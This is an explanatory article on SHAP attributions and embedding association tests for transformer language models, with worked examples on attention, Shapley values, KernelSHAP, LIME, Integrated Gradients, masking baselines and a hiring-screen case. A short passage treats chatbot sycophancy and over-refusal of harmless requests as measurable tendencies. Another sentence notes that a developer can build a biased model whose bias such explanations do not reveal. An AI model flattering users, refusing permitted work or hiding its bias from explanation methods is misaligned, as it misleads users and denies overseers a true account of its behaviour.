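# SHAP and embedding association tests as explanations of language models

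## What there is to explain in a language model

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and embedding association tests are two methods for examining machine-learning models that are too complicated to read directly. SHAP divides a single output of a model into contributions from the parts of the input. An embedding association test examines a model's vectors rather than its outputs, measuring how close the vectors for one set of words, such as women's names, lie to those for another set, such as words about housework. Both methods appeared in 2017, before large language models came into general use, and researchers have since applied both to those models. How much they explain about a language model depends on what one wants to know, which is easier to state after following a sentence through the model.

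### From a sentence to a score

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given "She passed the bar in" from a job application, the model assigns a probability to "2019" and to every other possible next word. Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that can also sort texts into classes.

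Software first cuts the sentence into tokens, the units in which a language model reads and writes text. A token is a word or a piece of a word. In English most tokens are whole words, but in other languages the software splits words more often. Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words.

A table then maps each token to a vector, a list of numbers called an embedding. Training tends to give similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts, so closeness between vectors roughly indicates closeness in meaning. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In a small example from Jurafsky and Martin, each word's vector counts how often "pie", "data" and "computer" occur near it in Wikipedia. The cosine between "information"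 and "digital" is 0.996, and between "information" and "cherry" it is 0.018. Vectors derived from text also reflect the social patterns in that text. If the training data often continue "The professor said that" with "he", a model may come to associate professors with male pronouns.

The vector from the table is static, so "bar" gets the same vector whether the applicant passed the bar exam or worked at a bar. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a chicken that did not cross the road because "it" was too tired, or because "it" was too wide. The pronoun means the chicken in the first sentence and the road in the second, and a static vector cannot express both. A transformer therefore computes contextual embeddings, which are vectors that change with the surrounding text.

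The mechanism that brings the context in is attention. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, defines the output of attention as a weighted sum of vectors. The network derives three new vectors from each token's current one, called a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the query for "bar" with the key for "passed" gives a score for how much "passed" should count in the new vector for "bar". A function called softmax turns all such scores for "bar" into positive weights that sum to one. In symbols, the attention output for token $i$ is

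$$s_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right),$$

where $q$, $k$ and $v$ are the queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the length of a key vector. Because the weights sum to one, the result is a weighted average.

For example, suppose the weights for "bar" are 0.1 on "She", 0.5 on "passed", 0.1 on "the" and 0.3 on "bar". Suppose also that the value vectors have only two components, and are (0, 4) for "passed", (2, 2) for "bar", and (0, 0) for "She" and "the". The weighted average is 0.5 × (0, 4) + 0.3 × (2, 2) = (0.6, 2.6). If "tended", with value vector (4, 0), replaces "passed" and the weights stay the same, the average becomes (2.6, 0.6), so "bar" has a different vector in each sentence. Because the weights sum to 1, "passed" can gain weight only if other tokens lose some.

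The network adds this result to the token's earlier vector, passes the sum through a further non-linear step, and repeats the procedure in the next layer. Models usually have 12 to 96 layers or more, according to Jurafsky and Martin. Each layer runs several attention computations in parallel (eight in the original transformer), each with its own weights. In models that generate text, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, while in models such as BERT, which read a text as a whole, it can also draw on later ones.

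What comes out at the end depends on the job. A classifier takes the final vector at one position and turns it into one score per class. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, describe the two common choices: the first position in BERT, the last in GPT-2. With two classes, the difference between the two scores is the log-odds, the logarithm of one class's probability divided by the other's:

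$$F(t) = \log \frac{p(\text{reject} \mid t)}{p(\text{invite} \mid t)}.$$

If an application $t$ gets a score of 1.6 for "reject" and 0.4 for "invite", the log-odds of rejection are 1.2, which corresponds to a probability of about 77%. Log-odds of zero mean even chances. Unlike a probability, log-odds have no upper or lower limit, which makes them convenient to divide into contributions that add up.

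A generator outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after "So long and thanks for". The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response is the product of these step-by-step probabilities (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026, *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*). A generator can also classify. For example, someone can paste in an application, ask whether to invite the applicant, and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token.

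### Three questions about a screening model

Suppose a firm uses a transformer to screen job applications, and the model rejects a woman who applied for a legal post. People might ask at least three questions about the model. Why did it reject this applicant? Does it represent women's names as closer to domestic words than men's names are? Does it tend to favour men?

Her own question, why the model rejected her, is about a prediction, meaning one output for one input. Lundberg and Lee built SHAP to answer such questions. It gives every token in her application an attribution score, which measures how much the token contributed to the output. A large positive score on "2019" would mean that, according to SHAP, the date pushed the log-odds towards rejection. SHAP calculates these scores using a rule from game theory, by comparing the model's outputs when different sets of tokens are present.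 *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists other methods that produce one number per token. These delete or replace single tokens, use gradients (how fast the output changes as the embeddings change), fit a simple model around one input, or read off the attention weights.

Association tests address the question about names and domestic words, which concerns a representation and involves no applicant. Caliskan and colleagues adapted the Implicit Association Test, a psychological experiment that infers people's associations from how quickly they sort words into categories, by replacing reaction times with cosines between word vectors. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) tests whether two sets of target words, such as women's and men's names, differ in how close they are to two sets of attribute words. They ran it on static embeddings, which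 give each name a single vector. In a transformer, a name's vector changes with the layer and the sentence, so anyone who repeats the test there must first choose which vectors to compare.

A tendency to favour men is a disposition, and the direct evidence on whether a model has it is the model's behaviour, meaning its outputs for many applications from men and from women. Researchers distinguish two kinds of bias measure. An embedding-level measure, also called "intrinsic" or "upstream", is computed from a model's vectors. A behaviour-level measure, also called "extrinsic" or "downstream", is computed from what a system outputs or decides. The embedding-level measure is easier to compute, so it would be useful if it predicted the behaviour-level one. It could do so where a system relies on embeddings. Jurafsky and Martin warn, for example, that a search system of this kind, used for hiring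 programmers or doctors, might wrongly rank documents with women's names lower.

An answer to one of the three questions does not settle the others without further evidence. The model may have rejected this woman because her application mentioned no law degree, and it might have rejected a man for the same reason. Its vectors for women's names may lie near "kitchen" and "laundry" while the final step of the classifier doesn't use that closeness. And it could favour men even on applications from which the firm has removed every name, if it marks down anyone who attended a women's college.

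### Dispositions

Here, a disposition is a model's tendency to behave in a certain way across a range of inputs, including inputs nobody has tried. Similarly, a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because fragility concerns what would happen in many possible falls.

For the screening model one can make this fairly exact. Take an application $x$ and prepare two copies, identical except that $x_w$ carries a woman's name and $x_m$ a man's. With $F$ as the log-odds of rejection, the model favours men over some range of applications if

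$$F(x_w) - F(x_m)$$

is positive on average over that range. This is only one way of spelling the claim out (it would miss the women's college), but it brings out two features that any version shares. The claim is about an average, so a single rejected woman cannot establish it and a single invited woman cannot refute it. It also needs a stated range. A model might favour men among applicants for engineering jobs and women among applicants for nursing jobs, and "favours men" without qualification would then be neither true nor false. The firm, for its part, cares most about next year's applications, which no test set contains.

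Two further examples come from chatbots. One is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. Suppose a user writes that a tax reform was a mistake, and the model agrees. The model might give the same verdict to anyone, so this exchange alone is not evidence of sycophancy. The evidence would be that, across many questions, the model reverses its verdict when the user states the opposite opinion.

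The other example is refusing too readily. A model that declines to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program has made a mistake, but one mistake does not amount to a tendency. To show over-refusal, researchers have to count refusals across many harmless requests, including ones that merely sound dangerous. They also have to measure how often the model refuses harmful requests, because a model that refuses almost nothing would score well on the harmless ones alone.

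Researchers draw a related distinction between local explanations, which account for one prediction, and global explanations, which describe the model as a whole. Shilpika and colleagues place SHAP among the local methods, which they separate from global analyses of a model's behaviour and of the knowledge it has taken in. An association test is global in the sense that it depends on no particular application, but it describes vectors. SHAP does describe behaviour, but only one application at a time. Neither method was made for claims that are both global and about behaviour, such as the claim that the model favours men.

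### Faithful and plausible explanations

Even an explanation of the right scope can be wrong about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. If the screening software highlights the words "no law degree", a recruiter will probably find the explanation plausible. It is faithful only if those words drove the score, which the recruiter cannot tell from the highlight.

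Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to confuse plausible explanations with faithful ones. In their example, a judge receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, worse than an obviously bad one, because the judge acts on it. They cite Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper, which introduced SHAP, among the works that blur the two properties.

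They conclude that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need it. The correct answers to the task cannot serve as a standard either, since an explanation has to account for a model's errors as well as its successes.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Sun treats utility, meaning whether an explanation helps people reach their goal, as a third property, and Jacovi and Goldberg use a thought experiment to show how far utility and faithfulness can diverge. In it, a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight would be a false account of what led to the model's output.

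Jacovi and Goldberg also advise asking how faithful an explanation method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs, rather than treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is simpler than the computation it describes, so it loses information and will be inaccurate for some inputs. Showing that a method fails somewhere is therefore easy and not very informative. A method might be faithful enough when a model judges the sentiment of film reviews but not when it answers questions, or reliable for one group of similar inputs but not for another.

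## How SHAP divides a prediction among tokens

SHAP bases its scores on a rule from cooperative game theory, published by Lloyd Shapley in 1953, for sharing credit among people who have worked together. Every possible team of players would achieve some result, and the rule determines how much of the full team's result to credit to each member. Sheh (2026), in *Shapley Values and the Reason for Explanation*, illustrates the problem with three people in a kayak. In an hour, Alice would cover 5 km alone, Bob 4 km and Carol 6 km. Alice and Bob together would cover 7 km, Alice and Carol 8 km, Bob and Carol 7 km, and all three 9 km.

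The distance Alice adds depends on who is already in the kayak. She adds 5 km if it is empty, 3 km if only Bob is in it, and 2 km if Carol is, with or without Bob. Shapley's rule averages the distance she adds over every order in which the three could board. She boards first in a third of the orders, second after Bob in a sixth, second after Carol in a sixth, and last in a third. Her credit is therefore 5/3 + 3/6 + 2/6 + 2/3 = 3⅙ km. Bob gets 2⅙ km and Carol 3⅔ km, which brings the total to 9 km.

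### Tokens as players

When SHAP explains a text, the players are the tokens of one input and the result is one number from the model, such as the log-odds that the screening model rejects an application. The value function $v(S)$ gives that number for a version of the text that keeps only the tokens in the set $S$.

SHAP can treat only some of the tokens as players. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that answer questions about images. Its players are the tokens of the question and patches of the image. The instruction on how to answer and the chat formatting stay in place in every run, so the scores don't measure how much the instruction contributed.

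If $N$ is the set of all $n$ players, the attribution score of token $i$ is its Shapley value:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The term in brackets is the change in output when token $i$ joins the tokens in $S$. The fraction is the probability that, in a random order of all the tokens, exactly those in $S$ come before $i$. With three players, this probability is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set of one and 1/3 for the set of two, as in the kayak example.

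The case for this formula over any other average rests on four axioms, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set out as follows:

- Completeness (efficiency): the scores sum to the output for the full text minus the output for the empty one.
- Symmetry: two tokens that make the same difference to every set of other tokens get the same score.
- Dummy: a token that makes no difference to any set gets zero.
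- Linearity: if one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.

The completeness identity is

$$v(N) - v(\varnothing) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i .$$

The tokens' SHAP values add up to the difference between the model's output for the full text and its output for the empty text. This is because adding the tokens one at a time, in any single order, changes the output by amounts that sum to that difference, and averaging over orders preserves the sum.

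Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies all four axioms, and the proof also shows how that rule handles interactions. Any value function with $v(\varnothing)=0$ is a sum of simple games, each of which has a fixed value if all the tokens in some set $T$ are present and zero otherwise. The tokens outside $T$ are dummies and get zero. The tokens inside $T$ are interchangeable, so symmetry and completeness force an equal split among them. By linearity, a token's total share is the sum of its shares in all the simple games, so any effect that needs several tokens at once is divided equally among them.

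### "Not good"

Suppose a model scores the sentiment of short reviews, with positive numbers for praise. It gives 0 for an empty text, −0.5 for "not", 2 for "good" and −1.5 for "not good". The two tokens can be added in only two orders.

| Order | Change from "not" | Change from "good" |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "good" | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| "good", then "not" | −3.5 | +2.0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −2.0 | +0.5 |

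The scores are −2.0 for "not" and +0.5 for "good", and they sum to −1.5, as completeness requires. The score for "good" is positive even though removing "good" and leaving "not" would raise the output from −1.5 to −0.5. Anyone who reads +0.5 as "this word made the review more positive" will wrongly expect the output to fall without it.

The arithmetic is correct. The effect of adding "good" to an empty text has half the weight in the average, and that effect (+2.0) outweighs the word's effect in the actual review. The simple games also give these scores. "Not" alone is worth −0.5 and "good" alone is worth 2, so without an interaction the pair would score 1.5. The real output is −1.5, which leaves an interaction of −3.0. This is split equally between the words, so "not" scores −0.5 − 1.5 = −2.0 and "good" scores 2 − 1.5 = +0.5. The interaction cannot be recovered from these two scores alone.

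Another example of negation is in the SHAP documentation's *Using custom functions and tokenizers*, where a BERT model classifies short texts by emotion and the players are whole words. For "i didnt feel humiliated", the log-odds of sadness are −1.84 when the entire text is masked and 5.63 for the full text, a probability of more than 99%. The scores are −0.197 for "i", −0.092 for "didnt", 1.217 for "feel" and 6.54 for "humiliated". They sum to 7.47, the difference between the two outputs. "Didnt" gets almost no credit although it reverses the meaning of the sentence. The word may hardly affect this model, or it may raise the output next to some words and lower it next to others, so that the effects cancel. The four scores are not enough to tell which.

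### What Lundberg and Lee added

Researchers had used Shapley values to explain individual predictions before 2017. The contribution of Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, was to show that several apparently different methods give explanations of one form,

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i z_i ,$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if token $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. The explanation is thus itself an additive model, a simple stand-in for the complicated one. They found six existing methods of this kind.

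Lundberg and Lee then required three properties. Local accuracy, which is the same as completeness, means that $g$ gives the model's actual output for the full text. Missingness means that a feature absent from the original input gets a score of zero. Consistency means that if a token contributes at least as much in a second model as in the first, whatever other tokens are present, its score must not be lower in the second. They proved that only Shapley values have all three properties.

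This result determines how to divide the output once we have a value function, but not which value function to use. Sarpong and Commey make the same point, and in their view the value function is often the most consequential choice in the procedure.

Lundberg and Lee also checked whether the division matches what people find reasonable. In one study, participants learned that a sickness score is 5 if a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 if the patient has neither. They then divided the score of a patient with both symptoms between the fever and the cough. The Shapley value of each symptom is 1, since each adds 5 when it comes first and −3 when it comes second. In a second study, participants divided money among three men, who had earned it according to the best score any of them got in a quiz. The men gave 5, 4 and 0 correct answers, and their Shapley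 values are 3, 2 and 0. People's most common answers agreed much better with SHAP than with the other methods tested.

The fever example has the same structure as "not good", because each symptom gets a positive score although adding it to the other lowers the total. The participants' answers therefore give some support to a division that can otherwise look perverse. The participants also knew the complete rule they were explaining, which partly answers Jacovi and Goldberg's objection that human judges do not understand the model. But the studies had only 30 and 52 participants and used rules that fit in a sentence. They are evidence about how people think credit should be divided, but provide little evidence about whether people can use such scores to understand a transformer.

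### Estimating the scores

Calculating SHAP values exactly requires running the model once for every subset of the tokens. Two tokens have four subsets, 20 tokens have $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576, and a 300-token application has about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, so software has to estimate the values.

Permutation sampling estimates each token's share of the prediction by adding the tokens in random orders. For each order, the program starts from the empty text, puts the tokens back one at a time, runs the model after each step and credits the new token with the change in the model's output. It then averages each token's credit across all the orders. For 20 tokens and 100 orders this takes about 1,900 runs, since the empty and full texts need only one run each. The estimates are right on average, and quadrupling the number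 of orders halves the typical error.

The changes within each order sum to the full difference, so completeness holds even if the program draws only one order. Satisfying it therefore doesn't mean the program has drawn enough orders. For "not good", a single draw would give "good" either −1.0 or +2.0, and completeness would hold in both cases.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, turns the problem into a regression. The program

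1. draws many subsets of the tokens and records the model's output $v(S)$ for each;
2. fits an additive model to those outputs by least squares, giving each subset the weight below;
3. forces the fit to be exact for the empty text and the full text;
4. reports the fitted coefficients as attribution scores.

The weight, or kernel, is

$$\pi(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)} .$$

The weight would be infinite for the empty and full texts, which is why step 3 treats them as constraints. With 20 tokens, a subset of one token has a weight of 0.05 and a subset of ten has a weight of about 0.000001. Very small and very large subsets therefore count most. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues explain that a single token's effect is easiest to see in these subsets. The regression gives the exact Shapley value if it includes all subsets and an estimate if it includes only a sample.

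For the review "not good", the constraints fix the regression's constant at 0 and the sum of the two coefficients at −1.5. The regression then fits the coefficients to the outputs for "not" alone (−0.5) and "good" alone (2), which have equal weight. Those outputs sum to 1.5, so the coefficients must total 3.0 less. Least squares divides this difference equally, which again gives −2.0 for "not" and +0.5 for "good". The additive model is exact for the full review but too low by 1.5 for each word on its own.

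In Lundberg and Lee's tests on decision trees, KernelSHAP reached a given accuracy with fewer model runs than direct sampling. An accurate estimate can still take thousands of runs per input, according to Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues, and one image can add more than a thousand tokens. They group image patches into larger players and train a second, smaller network to predict the scores. Once this network is trained, their method needs two runs of the main model per input and is 187 times faster than KernelSHAP. However, the network is trained on KernelSHAP estimates, so its scores approximate values that are themselves approximate.

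Partition SHAP instead saves runs by restricting the orders in which tokens can enter. According to the SHAP library's documentation, it works recursively through a hierarchy of features and produces Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for players who belong to groups. The program treats two halves of the text as two players and divides the credit between them. It then splits each half in two, measures what each part adds with the other half absent and with it present, and continues down to single tokens. Tokens in a group always enter together. A balanced hierarchy of 256 tokens has eight levels, so for each token the program considers $2^8$ = 256 combinations of neighbouring groups instead of $2^{255}$ sets of other tokens. The total computation grows with the square of the number of tokens.

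Grouping tokens can change their scores. Suppose "no law degree" raises the log-odds of rejection by 1.2, but only if all three words are present. Each word's Shapley value is then 0.4. If the hierarchy puts "law" and "degree" in one group, that group and "no" split the 1.2 equally, so "no" gets 0.6 and the other two words get 0.3 each. Both results are valid, but they would give a recruiter different ideas of how much "no" matters. According to the documentation, the two kinds of value are equal for a linear model.

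Partition SHAP may also stop before it reaches single tokens. According to *Partition explainer*, an older page of SHAP's documentation, the method often assigns credit to a whole chunk of the input. That makes some sense for text, where "law degree" is a more natural unit than either word.

### LIME and Integrated Gradients

Two other methods recur in comparisons with SHAP. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It also removes random words, runs the model and fits a linear model $g$ to the outputs:

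$$\min_{g}\; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $f(z)$ is the model's output for the altered text $z$, and $D$ is the distance between $z$ and the original $x$ (based on the cosine for text). The width $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. The term $\Omega$ limits how many words can have non-zero coefficients, to keep the explanation short.

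LIME gives more weight to texts close to the original, whereas KernelSHAP also puts heavy weight on nearly empty ones. For "not good", this can change the sign of a score. If $\sigma$ is so small that the empty text hardly counts, and both words stay in the explanation, the fit has to match only "not good", "not" and "good". The coefficients are then −1.0 for "good" and −3.5 for "not", which are the effects of adding each word last. They no longer add up to the full difference in output. Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME for choosing its weights by rule of thumb and so losing local accuracy, consistency or both. Someone who wants to know how the model behaves near the actual review might still prefer LIME's −1.0 for "good" to SHAP's +0.5.

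Ribeiro and colleagues give an example of a flaw that such scores can reveal. A classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism was right 94% of the time on held-out posts. For one post, LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. This count, made without LIME, independently supports the suspicion that the classifier was relying on a coincidental pattern in the dataset.

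Integrated Gradients uses the slope of the output instead of removing tokens. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define it for an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$ as

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

In a language model, $x_i$ is one component of a token's embedding, and the token's score is the sum of its components' scores. The baseline for text could be the zero vector. The program computes the gradient at 20 to 300 points along a straight line from the baseline to the input and averages the results. A single gradient at the input can miss the input's effect. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. For an input on the flat part, the gradient is zero even though the input made a difference. Integrating along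 the path includes the gradients where the function rises, and by the fundamental theorem of calculus the scores satisfy completeness.

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both satisfy completeness but can still divide the same output differently. If the output is the smaller of two inputs, with values 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input and Shapley values give half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues thought the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. They also argued that Integrated Gradients was the only method of its type to satisfy their axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later work found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and they supply four other sets of axioms that do single out Integrated Gradients within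 a class of methods. SHAP has a uniqueness theorem too, so uniqueness is not a reason to prefer either method.

### Removing a token

So far the values of $v(S)$ have been given. To compute them for a real model, the user has to choose one of several ways to represent the text with tokens removed.

Removing a token by deleting it often leaves fluent text with a different meaning. Without "no", the phrase "no law degree" becomes "law degree", and without "law" it becomes "no degree". The change in output then measures the effect of replacing one claim about the applicant with another. Deletion also moves the later tokens to new positions.

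A placeholder marks where a token was removed. The SHAP library uses the tokenizer's own mask token, or an ellipsis if there isn't one. It can also collapse a run of masked tokens into a single mask, which hides how many words are missing. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues instead change the attention mask, the setting that determines which positions the model can use, so that no information flows from the removed tokens to the others.

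The third option, which Lundberg and Lee use in their definition, is to average over other texts. They define $v(S)$ as the model's expected output given the tokens in $S$, which is its average output over all texts that share those tokens, weighted by how likely each text is. Nobody can list all such texts, so they propose two simplifications. The first is to fill the gaps with material from other inputs, whether or not it fits, which assumes that the features are independent. The second is to run the model once on an average input, which is harmless only if the model is linear. Neither assumption holds here, because words in a sentence depend on one another and transformers are not linear. The library's text masker uses a single masked version of the text and does no averaging, so its scores can differ greatly from those of the original definition.

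The choice can reverse a conclusion about the same model and review. Suppose the earlier numbers for "not good" came from deletion, so that $v$("good") = 2. If we instead fill the gap before "good" with words from other reviews, some results are positive ("very good") and some negative ("hardly good", "never good"). Suppose their average is 0.8 and the other three values stay the same. The score of "good" becomes (0.8 − 1.0)/2 = −0.1, so it now counts slightly toward a negative prediction. The score of "not" becomes −1.4, and the two scores still sum to −1.5.

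Sarpong and Commey give an even simpler example, in which the output is the product of two inputs that both equal 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), both Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give each input half the credit. With a baseline of (1, 0), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the second input, because only the second differs from the baseline. Each answer is correct for its own baseline, so an attribution score is incomplete unless the baseline is stated.

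Statisticians disagree about which average is better. In Sarpong and Commey's account, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum favour filling the gaps independently, because averaging only over realistic texts confuses association with causation. Suppose the screening model ignores names but marks down applicants from women's colleges. In realistic applications a woman's name makes a women's college more likely, so the name changes the expected output and can get a nonzero score even though the model doesn't use it. With independent filling the name gets zero. Aas, Jullum and Løland disagree because independent filling tests the model on combinations that never occur and can produce implausibly large scores for closely related features. The first argument seems stronger if the question is which tokens the model uses, but it does not refute the second.

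### Text unlike the training data

Sheh's example of an impossible combination is a one-year-old who is six feet tall. To estimate how much age contributes to a prediction, SHAP may combine the child's real age with heights from the rest of the data. The model was never trained on such a child, so its output is an extrapolation, but SHAP still includes that output in the average.

Masked text raises the same difficulty in nearly every run. A random order produces one version of the text for each number of remaining tokens, so about half of the versions of a 100-token application lack more than half of the text, and the model has to score fragments such as "She … the … in …". Sundararajan and colleagues suspected in 2017 that mixtures of input and baseline might be very different from the training data and distort the scores. BERT was trained on texts with some masked tokens, but the final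 training of a classifier built on it may have used only complete texts. A typical text generator is trained without masks.

Shapley scores correctly summarise the model's outputs for fragments of an application, but those outputs may have little to do with why the model rejected the complete application. The same doubt applies to tests that judge an explanation by removing tokens, since they also run the model on fragments. A developer can deliberately build a biased model so that explanations of this kind do not reveal its bias.

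One remedy is to train the model on inputs with tokens removed. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that removing a token is a valid test only if the model has learned from inputs with tokens removed in the same way. Otherwise the change in output may reflect extrapolation instead of the token's role. They built Steerling-8B, a language model that generates text by filling in masked positions. During training, the program draws a masking probability uniformly between 0 and 1 for each block of text, masks each token with that probability and trains the model to restore the originals. Every number of masked tokens in a block, from none to all, is therefore equally likely, which is also true of the random orders behind the Shapley formula.

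The mask token in such a model comes to mean "no information at this position", so $v(S)$ can reasonably be read as the prediction from the visible tokens alone. Madsen and colleagues use this baseline for Integrated Gradients, with a path from the mask's embedding to the token's. They say the model was trained on this path, which is slightly overstated because training covers only its two ends. The vectors in between are blends of a mask and a word, which do not occur in text. The argument is more convincing for SHAP, which uses only the ends.

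The remedy requires access to the model's training, so it cannot help a firm that has bought a finished model. However, Madsen and colleagues had earlier applied masking during fine-tuning, which takes much less computing power than training from scratch. Steerling-8B, which has other interpretability constraints too, comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

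Even with a well-chosen mask, a token's score depends on how the outputs are combined. Madsen and colleagues define a token's effect as the output for the full text minus the output with that token masked. If all four values for "not good" came from a model trained on masked text, that definition would give "good" a score of −1.0, while SHAP would still give it +0.5.

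## Attention and the limits of one score per token

Suppose a developer can remove tokens in a way that makes every value $v(S)$ a sensible prediction from a partial text. A 20-token input has about a million of these values, and SHAP condenses them into 20 scores. The kind of function the model computes determines whether anyone can work out the model's other outputs from those scores.

It is easy if the model is additive, meaning that its output is a constant plus one separate contribution per token. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, proved that Shapley values then recover each contribution exactly. To predict the output without three of the tokens, one subtracts their three scores. Other models contain interactions, which Shapley values split equally among the tokens involved. If $f_S$ is the value of the simple game (from Shapley's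 proof) that needs all the tokens in $S$, the score of token $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{f_S}{|S|}.$$

In an additive model, only the constant and the terms for single tokens differ from zero, so the scores leave nothing out. In any other model, many different sets of terms produce the same scores. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, think that research on SHAP puts far too little emphasis on this connection with additive models. The connection matters for language models because Leemann and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer cannot be additive, apart from trivial exceptions.

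### Ten times "perfect"

In an additive sentiment model where the word "perfect" contributes 1.5 and the constant is zero, the text "perfect" scores 1.5, "perfect perfect" scores 3, and a text that repeats the word ten times scores 15.

Now take a transformer with a single layer and no information about word order, and give it $k$ copies of "perfect". All the copies have the same embedding, so they also have the same query, key and value vectors. Every query therefore has the same dot product with every key, and softmax turns $k$ equal numbers into $k$ weights of $1/k$. The attention output is

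$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{1}{k}\, v = v ,$$

which does not depend on $k$. The network adds this vector to the embedding of "perfect", which does not depend on $k$ either. The remaining steps thus receive the same input for one copy as for ten, and they return the same output. An additive model's output would have to change with each copy, unless the word's weight is zero.

The theorem also covers additive models in which a word's weight depends on its position. Of these, a transformer of this kind can match only constants and models that depend on the first token alone. Extra attention heads do not help, since each head averages identical vectors.

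Leemann and colleagues extend the result to deeper models by induction. If all positions have the same vector going into a layer, they all have the same vector coming out, and that vector does not depend on the number of copies. The copies start identical, so they stay identical through any number of layers. In a model like GPT-2, the third copy can attend only to the first three, but three weights of 1/3 on identical vectors still give the same average.

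The proof assumes that the model receives no information about position, but practical transformers do. It also treats the special marker that BERT puts in front of every text as an ordinary token. With the marker, a text of repeated words no longer consists of identical tokens. The marker's share of the attention shrinks as the number of repetitions grows, so the output can change.

Leemann and colleagues argue that position information makes no practical difference. They reason that, to produce a sum, the steps after attention would have to undo the softmax for every possible sequence, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with length. This argument is weaker than the proof, because a sum is a very regular function and may not need a separate correction for each sequence. Suppose one head spreads its attention evenly over the marker and $n$ words. Its output can then contain both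 the words' total contribution divided by $n+1$ and the marker's share of attention, $1/(n+1)$. Dividing the first by the second gives the total, and a non-linear step could learn to approximate that division. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether trained transformers come close to being additive.

### Transformers trained on an additive rule

Leemann and colleagues generated texts, averaging 15 words, from ten words with fixed weights, including 1.5 for "perfect", 0 for "movie" and −1.5 for "worst". The sum of a text's weights gave the log-odds of a positive label. They trained BERT, GPT-2 and DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) on these texts, with position information and, for the BERT models, the marker. They then tested the models on texts that repeated only "perfect", where each repetition raises the correct log-odds by 1.5. The models' outputs stayed almost constant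 as the repetitions increased, however many layers the model had. The outputs of simple networks without attention rose with the correct log-odds, with some error.

This is a severe test, because only one training word in 20 was "perfect" and a long text containing only that word would almost never have occurred. On ordinary texts from the same source, the best linear fit to the transformers' outputs had a mean squared error of 0.20 to 0.51. The true log-odds in that dataset have a variance of about 5.6, so an additive model was probably a tolerable approximation there. The large failures occur on unusual texts, and SHAP runs the model on many such texts.

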